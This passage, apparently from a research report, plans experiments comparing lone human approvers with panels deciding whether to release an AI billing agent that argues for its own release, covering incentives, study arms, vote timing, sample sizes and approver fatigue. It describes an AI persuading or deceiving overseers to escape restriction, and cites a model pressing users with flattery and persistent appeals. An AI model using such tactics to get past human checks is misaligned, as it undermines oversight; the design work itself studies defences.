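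A second group should get a single written request from the same model, with no chance to reply. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message shifted opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. A conversation added about 3 or 4 points more. But conversation is not always more persuasive. In Akbulut and colleagues' health task, the model given only a goal was less likely than a set of one-sided information cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

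The written request also gives the cleanest estimate of ρ, the correlation between approvers' errors, because every approver reads the same words. In live conversations, two approvers may decide differently just because the model told them different things. If written requests caused far fewer wrongful releases than live conversations, the company could limit its agent to one message per request.

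The last comparison is with a paid human persuader. Without one, the experiment cannot show whether a panel's weakness is specific to AI or any determined advocate would have succeeded. The contest's results show that the choice of human matters a great deal. The last column gives the rise in agreement compared with a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Hourly pay and preparation | Rise in agreement, in points out of 100 |
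|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £12, no preparation | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | £24, three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30, about eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instruction to use information | 13 to 14 |

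The AI would look almost three times as persuasive as a human in an experiment that hired random online workers, but the gap would be much smaller in one that used coached debaters. The models also did better at changing which side people took, which is closer to a decision than a change in average agreement. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

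For release requests, a software engineer who understands billing systems might be a stronger opponent than a debating champion. The engineer should have time to study the case and be able to paste in prepared notes. The contest disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, and this may have slowed the human persuaders. The engineer's messages need the same labels as the model's, since someone paid by the hour to defend a false story may not try very hard. The contest paid its debaters a bonus based on how they did relative to the AI, which averaged £8.50 per conversation. A bonus for each release would serve the same purpose here.

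## Recruiting approvers and giving them something to lose

A bonus for each release gives a human persuader a reason to try hard, and approvers need a reason to judge carefully. An approver with nothing at stake might release the agent to see what happens, or refuse every request because holding out feels like winning. In the first AI-box games, for instance, gatekeepers gave up a small prize by releasing the AI but would have lost nothing by refusing. At a real company, an approver would have to answer for wrongly refusing a request as well as for wrongly approving one.

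### Paying for correct decisions

Money is the simplest stake. Suppose each approver judges 20 requests, half of them illegitimate. Each earns an hourly wage and starts with a £100 bonus, part of which they lose for each mistake. The lone approver assumed earlier, who grants 40% of illegitimate requests and 85% of legitimate ones, would on average wrongly grant 4 requests and wrongly refuse 1.5.

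| Loss per wrongful release | Loss per wrongful refusal | Bonus kept by the typical approver | Bonus kept by refusing everything | Bonus kept by approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | nothing | £60 | £100 | £0 |
| £10 | £2.50 | £56.25 | £75 | £0 |
| £5 | £5 | £72.50 | £50 | £50 |

If approvers lose money only for wrongful releases, they can do no better than refuse every request unread. Adding a £2.50 loss for wrongful refusals barely helps. An approver with the same d′ who chose the ideal level of strictness would keep about £79, which is £4 more than they would keep by refusing everything, but would have to work through all 20 requests.

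When half the requests are illegitimate, the typical approver earns more by judging each request than by approving or refusing everything only if a wrongful release costs them between a quarter and about 2.1 times as much as a wrongful refusal. Below that range, approving everything pays better, and above it, refusing everything does. If only one request in 20 is illegitimate, the range becomes 4.75 to 40 times. The ranges don't overlap, so no single pair of losses suits both the main experiment and the smaller group that sees few illegitimate requests. Using the same losses for both still seems better, because otherwise a difference in leniency might come from the pay. Approving everything would then pay best in the smaller group, but approvers who don't know the rate of illegitimate requests can't easily work that out.

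### When a panel shares the loss

Paying a panel for its joint decision can encourage members to leave the work to each other. Suppose that reading the logs takes two minutes, which an approver values at 40p, and reduces the chance of approving an illegitimate request from 80% to 40%. Assume also that reading them doesn't affect decisions on legitimate requests, that half the requests are illegitimate, that approvers err independently, and that a wrongful release costs £5.

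Reading the logs saves a lone approver an average of £1 per request, so it is worth the effort. On a panel of three that must agree, one member's reading affects the outcome only when the other two have approved. If each member loses the full £5 and nobody else reads, reading saves 64p, which is still worth one member's effort. Once one member reads, reading would save a second member only 32p, so the others skim. The panel then wrongly releases the agent 26% of the time, compared with 6.4% if all three had read the logs.

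If the members split the £5, reading saves each of them at most 21p, so nobody reads. The panel then wrongly releases the agent 51% of the time, compared with 40% for the lone approver.

Charging each member £5 for their own wrong vote, whatever the panel decides, gives them the same incentive to read as a lone approver. It also removes the reason for the strategic voting described earlier, because each vote affects the member's pay whether or not it changes the outcome. But real colleagues usually share the consequences of a bad decision, so panels tested this way may be more diligent than they would be at work. An experimenter could use individual losses for most panels and a shared loss for some, and measure how much less the panels with a shared loss read.

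### Harm to other people, audits and repairs

Some people care more about harming someone else than about losing £5. In *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery* (Barr and Serra, 2008), 195 Oxford students played a bribery game in which every accepted bribe cost five bystanders either 20p or 80p each. The share of students playing officials who refused every possible bribe was 6.7% when the harm was 20p per bystander and 28.6% when it was 80p. Only 65 students played officials, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

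It may also matter who the victims are. An earlier bribery experiment found that harm to others did not affect bribery, but its victims were other players who could also take part in bribery. Barr and Serra suggest that people don't hold back from harming those they expect to harm them. On that reasoning, the losses from a wrongful release should not fall on other approvers.

A charity makes a more sympathetic victim. In *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility* (van Veldhuizen, 2012), 76 people in Amsterdam played a bribery game in which each corrupt choice took 30 cents from a €50 donation to charity. Participants nominated charities they liked, and a random draw decided whose charity got the money. They still cut the donations to €31.40 on average. In the later rounds, participants playing officials who earned the same as the bribers accepted 91% of bribes, compared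 with 38% for those who earned more.

Everyone in those sessions faced a 0.3% chance of losing all their earnings each time a bribe went through. When van Veldhuizen removed that risk in further sessions, the better-paid officials accepted 79% of bribes and gave the charity less weight in their reasons. He suggests that even very light monitoring may signal that taking bribes is wrong. Every session had a charity, so the experiment cannot show how much the charity restrained people, and relying on a donation alone would be unwise. An experimenter could add a small chance of an audit, in which an approver has to explain one randomly chosen decision to a senior engineer.

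Reputation among colleagues is a stronger version of the same stake. Approvers who work together could agree beforehand to share their results with their team. The team should see both error rates, not just the rate of wrongful releases.

The experiment can also have real but reversible consequences. An approved agent might get access to a copy of the billing system with invented customers. For each wrongful release, the approver would spend ten minutes restoring the database from a backup, and for each wrongful refusal, ten minutes correcting invoices by hand. Nobody then has to lie about what is at stake. The repairs should wait until the end of the session, since doing them immediately would reveal which decisions were wrong. However, an approver who knows the customers are invented may still release the agent out of curiosity.

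### Real choices and larger stakes

The test should have approvers make decisions, not just report how convinced they feel, since a model's effects on attitudes may not predict its effects on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found that conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.

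Imaginary money is a poor substitute too. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, told people that no real money would leave their accounts, then had chatbots ask them for up to $100. In the comparison group, those who agreed to pay gave an average of $62 to a children's charity and $61 to a chatbot that asked for money for no particular cause, and they would probably have given less if the money had been their own.

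In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave 2,012 American e-book readers a real but minor choice, which was to pick a book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot tried to sell the sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that listed these books first. Everyone could then swap their book for $1. The researchers chose that amount because about 35% of people in a pilot kept the book when offered $1, while almost everybody took $2. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others did.

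The stakes in a panel experiment need similar calibration, because if they are so high that everyone refuses, any difference between one approver and three will be hidden. But no choice in the book experiment could be wrong, so it shows how far a chatbot can steer people but not how often it would lead them to make a mistake.

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi to see whether people stop making mistakes when enough money depends on it. The students tried reasoning problems with well-known pitfalls, such as estimating how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. They could earn nothing, $1.30, or $130, which was more than their typical monthly income. They spent about as long on the problems for $1.30 as for nothing, and about 40% longer for $130.

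Yet the large bonus significantly reduced errors in only one of the six tasks, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Experimental economists and students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with each step up in pay.

These problems involved no persuader, but they suggest that higher stakes improve people's attention more than their insight. An approver with more to lose may be more likely to open the repair ticket, but no better at seeing through a clever explanation of why the ticket doesn't matter. If so, an experiment with modest stakes would overestimate how often real approvers miss the ticket, but could still give a fair estimate of how often they fall for the explanation.

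### How to describe the task

Many economists write instructions in neutral language, so that words like "bribe" don't influence what people do. *Neutral versus Loaded Instructions in a Bribery Experiment* (Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt, 2002) compared neutral with realistic wording. In the realistic version, a firm could make private payments to a public official, who decided whether to permit a polluting plant. In the neutral version, "player 1" could send a "transfer" to "player 2", who chose X or Y. Officials granted permission 32.4% of the time with the realistic wording and 43.3% with the neutral wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

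This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The experiment had only 18 pairs of players in each version, and individual officials' permission rates ranged from 0% to 93%. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range from 33 percentage points fewer permissions with the realistic wording to 11 points more.

Other experiments have found clear effects of wording. Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt describe one in which people cooperated less when the experimenters called a game the "Wall Street Game" rather than the "Community Game". Krajčová and Ortmann (2008), in *Testing Leniency Programs Experimentally*, found that loaded instructions in a bribery experiment affected men and women differently. In Barr and Serra's game, realistic wording raised the share of students who offered no bribe from 10% to 40%. The share of officials who refused all bribes rose from 10% to 26%, but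 that rise could be due to chance. Barr and Serra suspect that students can imagine themselves as citizens paying a bribe, but that those playing officials were acting a part.

A release experiment can't use fully neutral wording, because tickets and logs mean little without a story. But the instructions should avoid words like "escape" and "box", which suggest a game that approvers win by refusing.

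### Crowdworkers, students and professionals

If Barr and Serra are right about role play, the best approvers are people who might really hold the post. Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt cite an experiment in China in which realistic instructions affected managers much more than students. Expertise may also change how well the persuader does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But students and finance professionals behaved much alike in Bachler and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, so professionals may not always be worth the extra cost.

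Online workers are the cheapest to recruit in large numbers, and experimenters can screen them. Salvi and colleagues turned away about 65% of applicants because they seldom read e-books, banned AI tools and web searches, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. For release requests, an experimenter could select people who have worked with databases or support tickets. A ban on other AI tools would matter here because an approver who pastes the agent's messages into another chatbot effectively adds a member to the panel.

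A sensible plan would compare lone approvers with panels using a large group of screened online workers, then repeat the most important parts with a smaller group of engineers who approve access requests for a living. Students are convenient for in-person panel sessions, but few have been responsible for a company's data.

A model will press its case even when the user has business experience. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned the model's recommendation, it replied with more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix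 of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with them.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because only some of them tried to check the model's answers. The critic Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, standing by a recommendation was not necessarily a fault. A matched pair of release requests avoids this problem, because the ticket determines which answer is right. The study is still a reason for caution about asking the billing agent more questions, which is the most natural way to check its story.

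### Training and promises to refuse

The consultants study recommends teaching employees to recognise a model's persuasive tactics and to check its facts outside the chat. Such training could make approvers more discerning, or only more suspicious. In a study of 274 people by Fan and colleagues, some participants took a 15-minute tutorial in which they played a language model being trained. Their odds of being persuaded afterwards were 42% lower than those of participants who had watched a video about the history of AI.

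But the tutorial seemed to reduce agreement with the charity's appeal as well as with the unexplained demand for money. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. This hints at better judgement, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the money was imaginary. An experimenter who trains approvers should check whether the training raises d′ or only the criterion, and should train lone approvers and panel members in the same way.

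Some recruits may have already decided to refuse. That suited the AI-box games, which tested people who said nothing could persuade them, but it would distort a comparison between one approver and a panel. If one recruit in 20 refuses everything, 14% of three-person panels will include at least one such person and, if approval must be unanimous, will never release anything. A few practice requests without a persuader would help identify these people before the experimenter assigns anyone to a group. Removing them afterwards would be riskier, because someone might refuse everything in reaction to the persuader.

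Approvers could promise in writing to approve a request only if they have personally found the system's name on the repair ticket. Unlike a promise to refuse, this would let them grant legitimate requests, and it would give them a reason to leave the conversation and check the ticket. Since the promise might work as well as adding a second approver, the experiment should test it in a separate group rather than include it in everyone's instructions.

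### Checking that approvers believed the scenario

Stakes affect people only if they believe the stakes are real. Enke and colleagues used a laboratory that strictly forbids deceiving participants, told the students that everything in the instructions was true, and reminded them of the possible bonus just before the main tasks. A panel experiment can do the same, within the limits on deception discussed in a later section.

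After the last decision, and before explaining the study, the experimenter should ask approvers what they thought it was about. The experimenter can then ask whether they believed they were talking to an AI, whether they believed their mistakes would really cost money, and whether they would have decided differently at work. The open question should come first because the later ones reveal what the experimenter is worried about. Salvi and colleagues similarly asked people whether they had noticed any bias before asking which books the system had favoured. Only 22% of those whom the chatbot had openly tried to persuade reported any bias.

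People's answers may also depend on what they decided. An approver who released the agent might later claim, as an excuse, never to have believed it was real. Dropping everyone who reports doubt would then remove wrongful releases from the results. The main analysis should include everyone, with a second analysis of only those who say they believed, for comparison.

The software can supplement these answers by logging whether each approver opened the ticket and how long they spent on it. Approvers who read little may still believe the money is real, since the students in Nairobi worked no longer for a believable $1.30 than for nothing. But if approvers with £100 at stake approve requests without ever opening the ticket, the experimenter should find out why before attributing the approvals to the persuader.

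## Comparing one approver with a panel

A panel of two differs from a lone approver in several ways. Two people read the logs, each knows that a colleague is also deciding, they may talk to each other, and the billing agent has to convince both. If panels wrongly released the agent less often, a company would want to know which difference was responsible, because collecting two separate votes is easier than getting both people online together in the middle of the night for a discussion.

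### The arms and what each one adds

The experimenter therefore needs to randomly assign people to several groups, called arms. Each arm in this table differs from the one above it in one way.

| Arm | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lone approver | One person, after a private conversation with the persuader | |
| Simulated panel | Two lone approvers, whose votes the experimenter combines afterwards | A second vote |
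| Silent panel | Two people who know that each has a veto but never communicate | Awareness of a colleague |
| Interacting panel, private conversations | Two people who talk to each other before the final vote | Discussion |
| Interacting panel, shared conversation | Two people who meet the persuader together | What each sees of the persuader |

Simulated and silent panels are both nominal panels. Comparing them shows whether people judge differently when they know someone else could also stop the agent.

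Comparing unanimity with majority rule requires panels of three, because a majority of two people is both of them. If panel members vote without discussion, the experimenter could apply either rule to the same votes. But people may vote differently when they hold a veto, so each panel should know its rule from the start. The results for majority rule will depend heavily on the requests. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* combined the separate answers of up to 25 online workers by majority vote. Larger groups did better on a test of common reasoning errors but worse on logic problems where most workers shared the same bias. An average over all release requests would hide a similar difference between types of request.

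*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared private with shared conversations, although its AI was there to help. The researchers gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem in which each member had facts that the others lacked. Without an AI, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate. With one, 56.5% did, whether it messaged each member privately or wrote to the whole group.

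That tie is weak evidence that the choice makes no difference, because with 46 groups in each arm, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 29 percentage points or more. Both versions of the AI also made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. This was useful in the experiment because the AI did not have the right answer and did not favour any option, but a persuader that made panels more agreeable in the same way could get itself released.

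The persuader should behave the same way in arms meant to differ only in their approvers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether warning labels weaken a chatbot's persuasion, the server running the chatbot never received the participant's arm assignment, so the chatbot could not adapt to it. In a release experiment, researchers could tell the persuader in every private conversation that one or more people must approve.

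If the persuader remembers one member's objections when it talks to the other, a silent panel differs from a simulated one in two ways, which complicates the comparison. The experimenter could run half of the silent panels without this shared memory, to compare with simulated panels, and half with it, to compare with interacting panels.

### Panels built from separate votes

Simulated panels need few participants because each lone approver can belong to many of them. If 60 people judge the same request alone, they form 1,770 different pairs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) built pairs this way in *Beyond AI advice*, using the answers of people who had each judged the same case without help.

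Both members of a simulated pair should judge the same request, so that the result includes any correlation the request causes between their errors. Suppose one request fools 70% of lone approvers and another fools 10%, an average of 40%. If both members must approve, simulated pairs would approve the first request 49% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The average is 25%, well above the 16% expected from independent errors. Sixty people form 1,770 pairs, but those pairs still contain only 60 people's opinions, so the experimenter should calculate the margin of error by resampling people and requests rather than counting each pair as a separate observation.

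Approvers should also state their confidence. In *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*, Meyen (2020) found that real groups were more accurate than a simple majority of separate votes, and about as accurate as separate votes weighted by confidence. The ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, so two approvals at 60% confidence count for less than one refusal at 90%. If a three-person panel does better than a simple majority of separate votes, that may be only because its members deferred to whoever was surest. If approval must be unanimous, weighting the votes doesn't change the outcome, but the confidence ratings may predict who gives in to the others.

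A simulated panel can't show diffusion of responsibility, because its members believed they were deciding alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes several experiments in which a second person added little. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one study pairs checked no more in total than one person working alone.

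Cymek's experiments had people search images for rare targets, as in breast screening. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither showed signs of slackening. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments. Silent panels may therefore lose little to diffusion of responsibility as long as members can't see each other's votes. However, the experiments were small, each with about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs.

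Simulated panels also leave out discussion, which can change the result in either direction. In Horten's bribery game, half a minute of chat removed most of the protection that a second official provided. But *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that averaging the estimates agreed on by four groups of five people was more accurate than averaging 5,180 people's separate estimates. Those groups had not just spent ten minutes with a persuader, so the result may not apply to panels that have.

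### Matching the time

A panel of three takes three times as much human time as a lone approver. If the persuader talks to each member privately, it also spends three times as long. There are two fair ways to match the panel with the lone approver, each suited to a different practical question.

| Comparison | Time for a lone approver | Time for each of three members | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
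| Equal persuader time per approver | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Should we require two more approvals? |
| Equal total time | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | Should we spend 45 minutes of staff time on one person or three? |

Suppose every 15 minutes an approver spends on a case includes 5 minutes with the records and 10 with the persuader. Giving each approver equal time lets a company see what happens if it adds others to its present approver, who carries on as before. But a panel might do better just because people spent 30 more minutes on the case. Giving the single approver and the panel the same total time rules out that explanation.

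It also exposes the lone approver to the persuader for 30 minutes, which could be worse than 10 minutes. Another group of lone approvers could therefore spend 10 minutes with the persuader and 35 with the records. If they did as well as a panel of three, the company could get the same protection without finding two more people.

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) tested whether a persuader in a shared conversation does worse when others write most of the messages, using groups made up entirely of language models. An adversarial model wrote half of the messages when it faced one other model and a tenth when it faced nine, yet the larger group ended up only slightly less misled. People may behave differently, but an experimenter should not assume that a persuader's influence shrinks in proportion to its share of the conversation.

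The main comparison should give each approver the same amount of time, since companies would be considering whether to require another approval. While interacting panels talk, lone approvers and silent panels should get the same number of minutes to reread the records. Otherwise, a benefit from rereading could be mistaken for a benefit from discussion.

### When to take the votes

Three secret votes make it possible to trace who changed their mind and when:

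1. Each approver reads the rules, the ticket, the logs and a bare notice that the agent wants to resume, then casts a first vote.
2. The persuader makes its case, and each approver votes again.
3. The panel discusses the request or, in the other arms, approvers reread the records. Everyone then casts a final vote, which decides the matter.

Suppose 100 panels of two each judge an illegitimate request, and 28 release the agent. Perhaps both members had already approved in all 28 panels when they cast their second votes, and discussion changed nothing. Or perhaps both had approved in only 16 panels and 48 were split, and discussion then turned 12 of the split panels into approvals. The company should look for less similar approvers if the request fooled both members, and restrict discussion if one member persuaded the other.

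A group's final answers alone rarely show how many members disagreed before the discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city for a sporting event, then asked each member what the group had decided. In 254 groups, all five gave the same answer, including any who had disagreed at first.

Approvers vote before the persuader speaks because nobody can reliably reconstruct an uninfluenced judgement afterwards. Berger and colleagues compared two ways of combining a person's judgement with an AI's. In the usual arrangement, the person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. Separate judgement was more accurate on all ten datasets, which included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting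 faked videos, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. People who saw the advice were not good enough at telling when to follow it. When the AI was right and they disagreed, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time.

Using Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking rule for release requests would be a mistake because it gives the AI a vote. The billing agent would always vote for its own release, so it would need only one of two people to agree. If each person wrongly approved 25% of requests without hearing from the agent, the agent would get out 44% of the time. The AI in Berger and colleagues' data was also an honest classifier that was right in 77% of cases. When it was wrong, separate judgement did about 12 points worse than advice. Release panels could still adopt the timing of the human judgement without giving the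 AI a vote.

In the same data, when people disagreed with wrong advice, they stuck to their own answer 80% of the time. Casting a first vote might therefore make approvers harder to persuade, whether or not the agent is telling the truth. If so, an experiment that always takes a first vote could underestimate the danger at a company that doesn't. To check, the experimenter could have a random half of each arm read the records without casting a first vote.

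### How many approvers and panels

An experiment needs enough people to have a good chance of detecting a difference if there is one. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting it, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two wrongful-release rates p₁ and p₂, the number of units needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)².

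The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A unit is whatever produces one decision, so a two-person panel counts as one unit. The table applies the formula to the rates predicted earlier, with one illegitimate request per unit.

| Comparison | Wrongful release rates | Units per arm | People in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver and two, independent errors | 40% and 16% | 51 | 153 |
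| One approver and two, ρ = 0.5 | 40% and 28% | 240 | 720 |
| One approver and three, ρ = 0.5 | 40% and 22.4% | 105 | 420 |
| Two approvers and three, ρ = 0.5 | 28% and 22.4% | 940 | 4,700 |

*Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, uses a slightly different formula that gives 54 and 244 units for the top two rows. Most of the increase between the rows occurs because halving the expected difference quadruples the required sample, a general rule also given in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. Quadrupling 51 gives 204, and the rest of the increase occurs because a rate of 28% varies more from sample to sample than a rate of 16%.

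An experimenter who planned the study assuming that approvers err independently could easily miss a real difference. With 50 units per arm and true rates of 40% and 28%, the experiment would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the difference, because only gaps of about 18 points or more would be statistically significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of both problems in small studies.

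Each unit can judge more than one request. At 20 minutes per request, including discussion, an 80-minute session fits two illegitimate requests and two legitimate ones. Two decisions by the same unit carry less information than decisions by two units, because a trusting approver tends to be trusting both times. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity between one unit's decisions on different requests, whereas ρ concerns different approvers' decisions on the same request. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* corrects for the similarity by multiplying the required number of decisions by 1 + ICC × (m − 1), where m is the number of decisions per unit.

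With an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and two illegitimate requests per unit, the factor is 1.2. The experiment then needs 240 × 1.2 = 288 decisions per arm, which takes 144 units, or 432 people instead of 720. Ten illegitimate requests per unit would reduce the number of units to 67, but no number of requests could bring it below 48. An intraclass correlation of 0.2 is at the upper end of what is common in educational research, and nobody has measured the correlation for release requests.

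These formulas are good enough for a budget, but for the final plan the experimenter should simulate the whole experiment. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this by fitting a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, replacing the pilot's effects with the ones the experiment was meant to detect, and simulating experiments of different sizes. Those with about 300 participants had more than 80% power.

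### The statistical model and the main test

Clinical trials that compare group therapy with individual treatment face a similar problem, because patients in the same group influence each other while patients treated alone do not. *Recommendations for the analysis of individually randomised controlled trials* handles this with a group effect that applies only in the arm that has groups. It deals with continuous outcomes, but the same idea works for yes-or-no votes in a mixed logistic model. For illegitimate requests, the log odds that approver a, in panel g, votes to approve request r are

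β₀ + β₁P + P·u(g) + v(a) + w(r) + P·s(r).

P is 1 for panel members and 0 for lone approvers, so β₁ shows whether people vote differently when they belong to a panel. The other terms are random effects, which vary around zero. They account for differences in leniency between panels (u) and between approvers (v), and for differences in how deceptive the requests are (w). The last term, s, allows the effect of panel membership to vary between requests.

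This model suits the second votes, which people cast before any discussion. The company, however, cares about releases, and a panel can release the agent less often even if β₁ is zero, simply because both members must agree. The main test should therefore use each unit's final decision. Since a unit makes only one decision per request, the panel and approver effects merge into a single unit effect, and the log odds of release are

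α₀ + α₁P + u(g) + w(r) + P·s(r).

A suitable main test would be a two-sided test, at the 5% level, of whether α₁ differs from zero. It would compare lone approvers with two-person interacting panels that have private conversations, equal persuader time per approver and a unanimity rule. Before collecting data, the experimenter should preregister (publish) the plan for this test, along with the rules for excluding people and for simplifying the model if the software cannot fit it. Otherwise the experimenter might be tempted to pick whichever of the many arms and votes gave the most striking result. The published result should also give the difference in percentage points, which most managers will understand more easily than log odds.

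The experimenter should run the same analysis on legitimate requests. Showing that a panel judges better than an equally strict lone approver would be much harder. If ρ is 0.5, the expected advantage is about three points on legitimate requests, as in the earlier example, and detecting it would take several thousand units per arm. An experiment of realistic size can estimate this advantage but probably can't establish that it exists.

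### How the comparison can go wrong

Dropouts are a bigger problem for panels than for lone approvers, because when one member leaves, the whole panel is lost. Córdova and colleagues had to exclude 48 of their 186 groups, 42 of them because someone never cast a final vote. Alsobay and colleagues lost 18% of their groups of six and 9% of their groups of five, though the difference could be due to chance.

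Suppose 15% of panels break up after the persuader has started, and the rest wrongly release the agent 28% of the time. Counting the broken panels as refusals gives a wrongful release rate of 24%, while counting them as releases gives 39%, almost the same as a lone approver's 40%. The main test can use the panels that finish, but the experimenter should report both extremes. Comparing first votes also helps, because if the people who left had refused more often than those who stayed, the panels that finished are unusually trusting.

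Impatient people may leave while waiting for a partner, which could make panel members more patient on average than lone approvers. To avoid this, the software should wait until two people are present and only then decide at random whether they become a panel or two lone approvers.

People who have finished may tell others the answers. One sign of a leak is that later participants do better while spending less time on the ticket. Matched pairs are a better test, because someone who has heard that the invoice request is a trick will refuse the legitimate version too. A leak therefore makes people better at one version and worse at the other. Members of a silent panel may also find a way to talk to each other. If so, they will agree with each other more often than with other people who judged the same request under the same conditions.

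A dominant member can turn an interacting panel into something close to a lone approver. In Alsobay and colleagues' groups without a facilitator, all members contributed at least one new fact only 39% of the time. To detect dominance, the experimenter can check how often panels that split on the second vote end up with the decision favored in that vote by whoever wrote more. If the amount written made no difference, the two would match about half the time. A much higher figure means the panel's decision depends mostly on who writes more.

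Having too few distinct requests is harder to notice, because the results can still look precise. Wachowiak and colleagues used four scenarios with their human participants and treated them as fixed in the analysis, so strictly speaking their averages apply only to those four. In their simulations with 14 scenarios, the dishonest model's success rate ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* shows how brain-imaging studies have overstated their effects by testing many people on a few pictures or words and then generalising to all such material. Showing everyone the same items in the same order makes this worse, because the effect of an item can't then be separated from the effect of its position.

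Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for instance from 40 people who each respond to 40 items. Forty ten-minute conversations would take an approver most of a working day. Researchers comparing single approvers with panels could instead write 20 matched pairs of requests, each with a legitimate and an illegitimate version, and use the same pairs in every arm. Each single approver or panel would receive the illegitimate version from two pairs and the legitimate version from two others.

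Even 20 illegitimate requests may be too few for the sample size calculated above. Suppose a second approver reduces wrongful releases by 12 percentage points on average, but this benefit varies between requests with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 20 illegitimate requests, the experiment would need about 237 units per arm instead of 144. With only seven, no number of approvers would give it 80% power. If repeating the analysis without one request changes the result substantially, the experiment may have too few requests.

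## Repeated exposure: fatigue, rapport and rotation of approvers

A single 80-minute session tests approvers when they are fresh and have just met the persuader. At a real company, the person on night duty might deal with the billing agent for months. In that time they may grant it forty honest requests, grow bored with reading tickets, and notice how the agent tends to argue. Some of these changes would make them easier to fool and others harder, so a single session could understate or overstate the danger.

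### Three ways an approver can change

Approvers may tire and read less carefully (fatigue), come to like or trust this particular agent (rapport), or get better at spotting its tricks (learning). Fatigue and rapport can both increase wrongful releases, so an experimenter could not distinguish them by counting wrongful releases alone. Approval rates for legitimate requests help to tell them apart. This table uses invented figures for a lone approver who starts with the usual rates of 40% for wrongful releases and 85% for legitimate approvals.

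| What has changed | Illegitimate requests granted | Legitimate requests granted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 85% | 1.29 |
| Fatigue | 55% | 75% | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 55% | 92% | 1.28 |
| Learning | 25% | 85% | 1.71 |

A tired approver partly guesses, which brings the two rates closer together. An approver who trusts the agent becomes more lenient towards everything it asks for, so d′ hardly changes.

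Fatigue and rapport will be harder to separate in real data, because an approver who likes the agent may stop opening the ticket, which would lower d′ just as fatigue does. A few days' rest would help distinguish them, since fatigue should lift while rapport should persist. It would also help to introduce an unfamiliar agent with a different name. Rapport with the old agent should then have little effect, but approvers should still recognise any tricks they have learned to spot.

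### An adviser that is always wrong

The best evidence on whether people learn to distrust a chatbot comes from the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones and colleagues. Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly puzzles about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes per question. The adviser argued for the answer the researchers had assigned.

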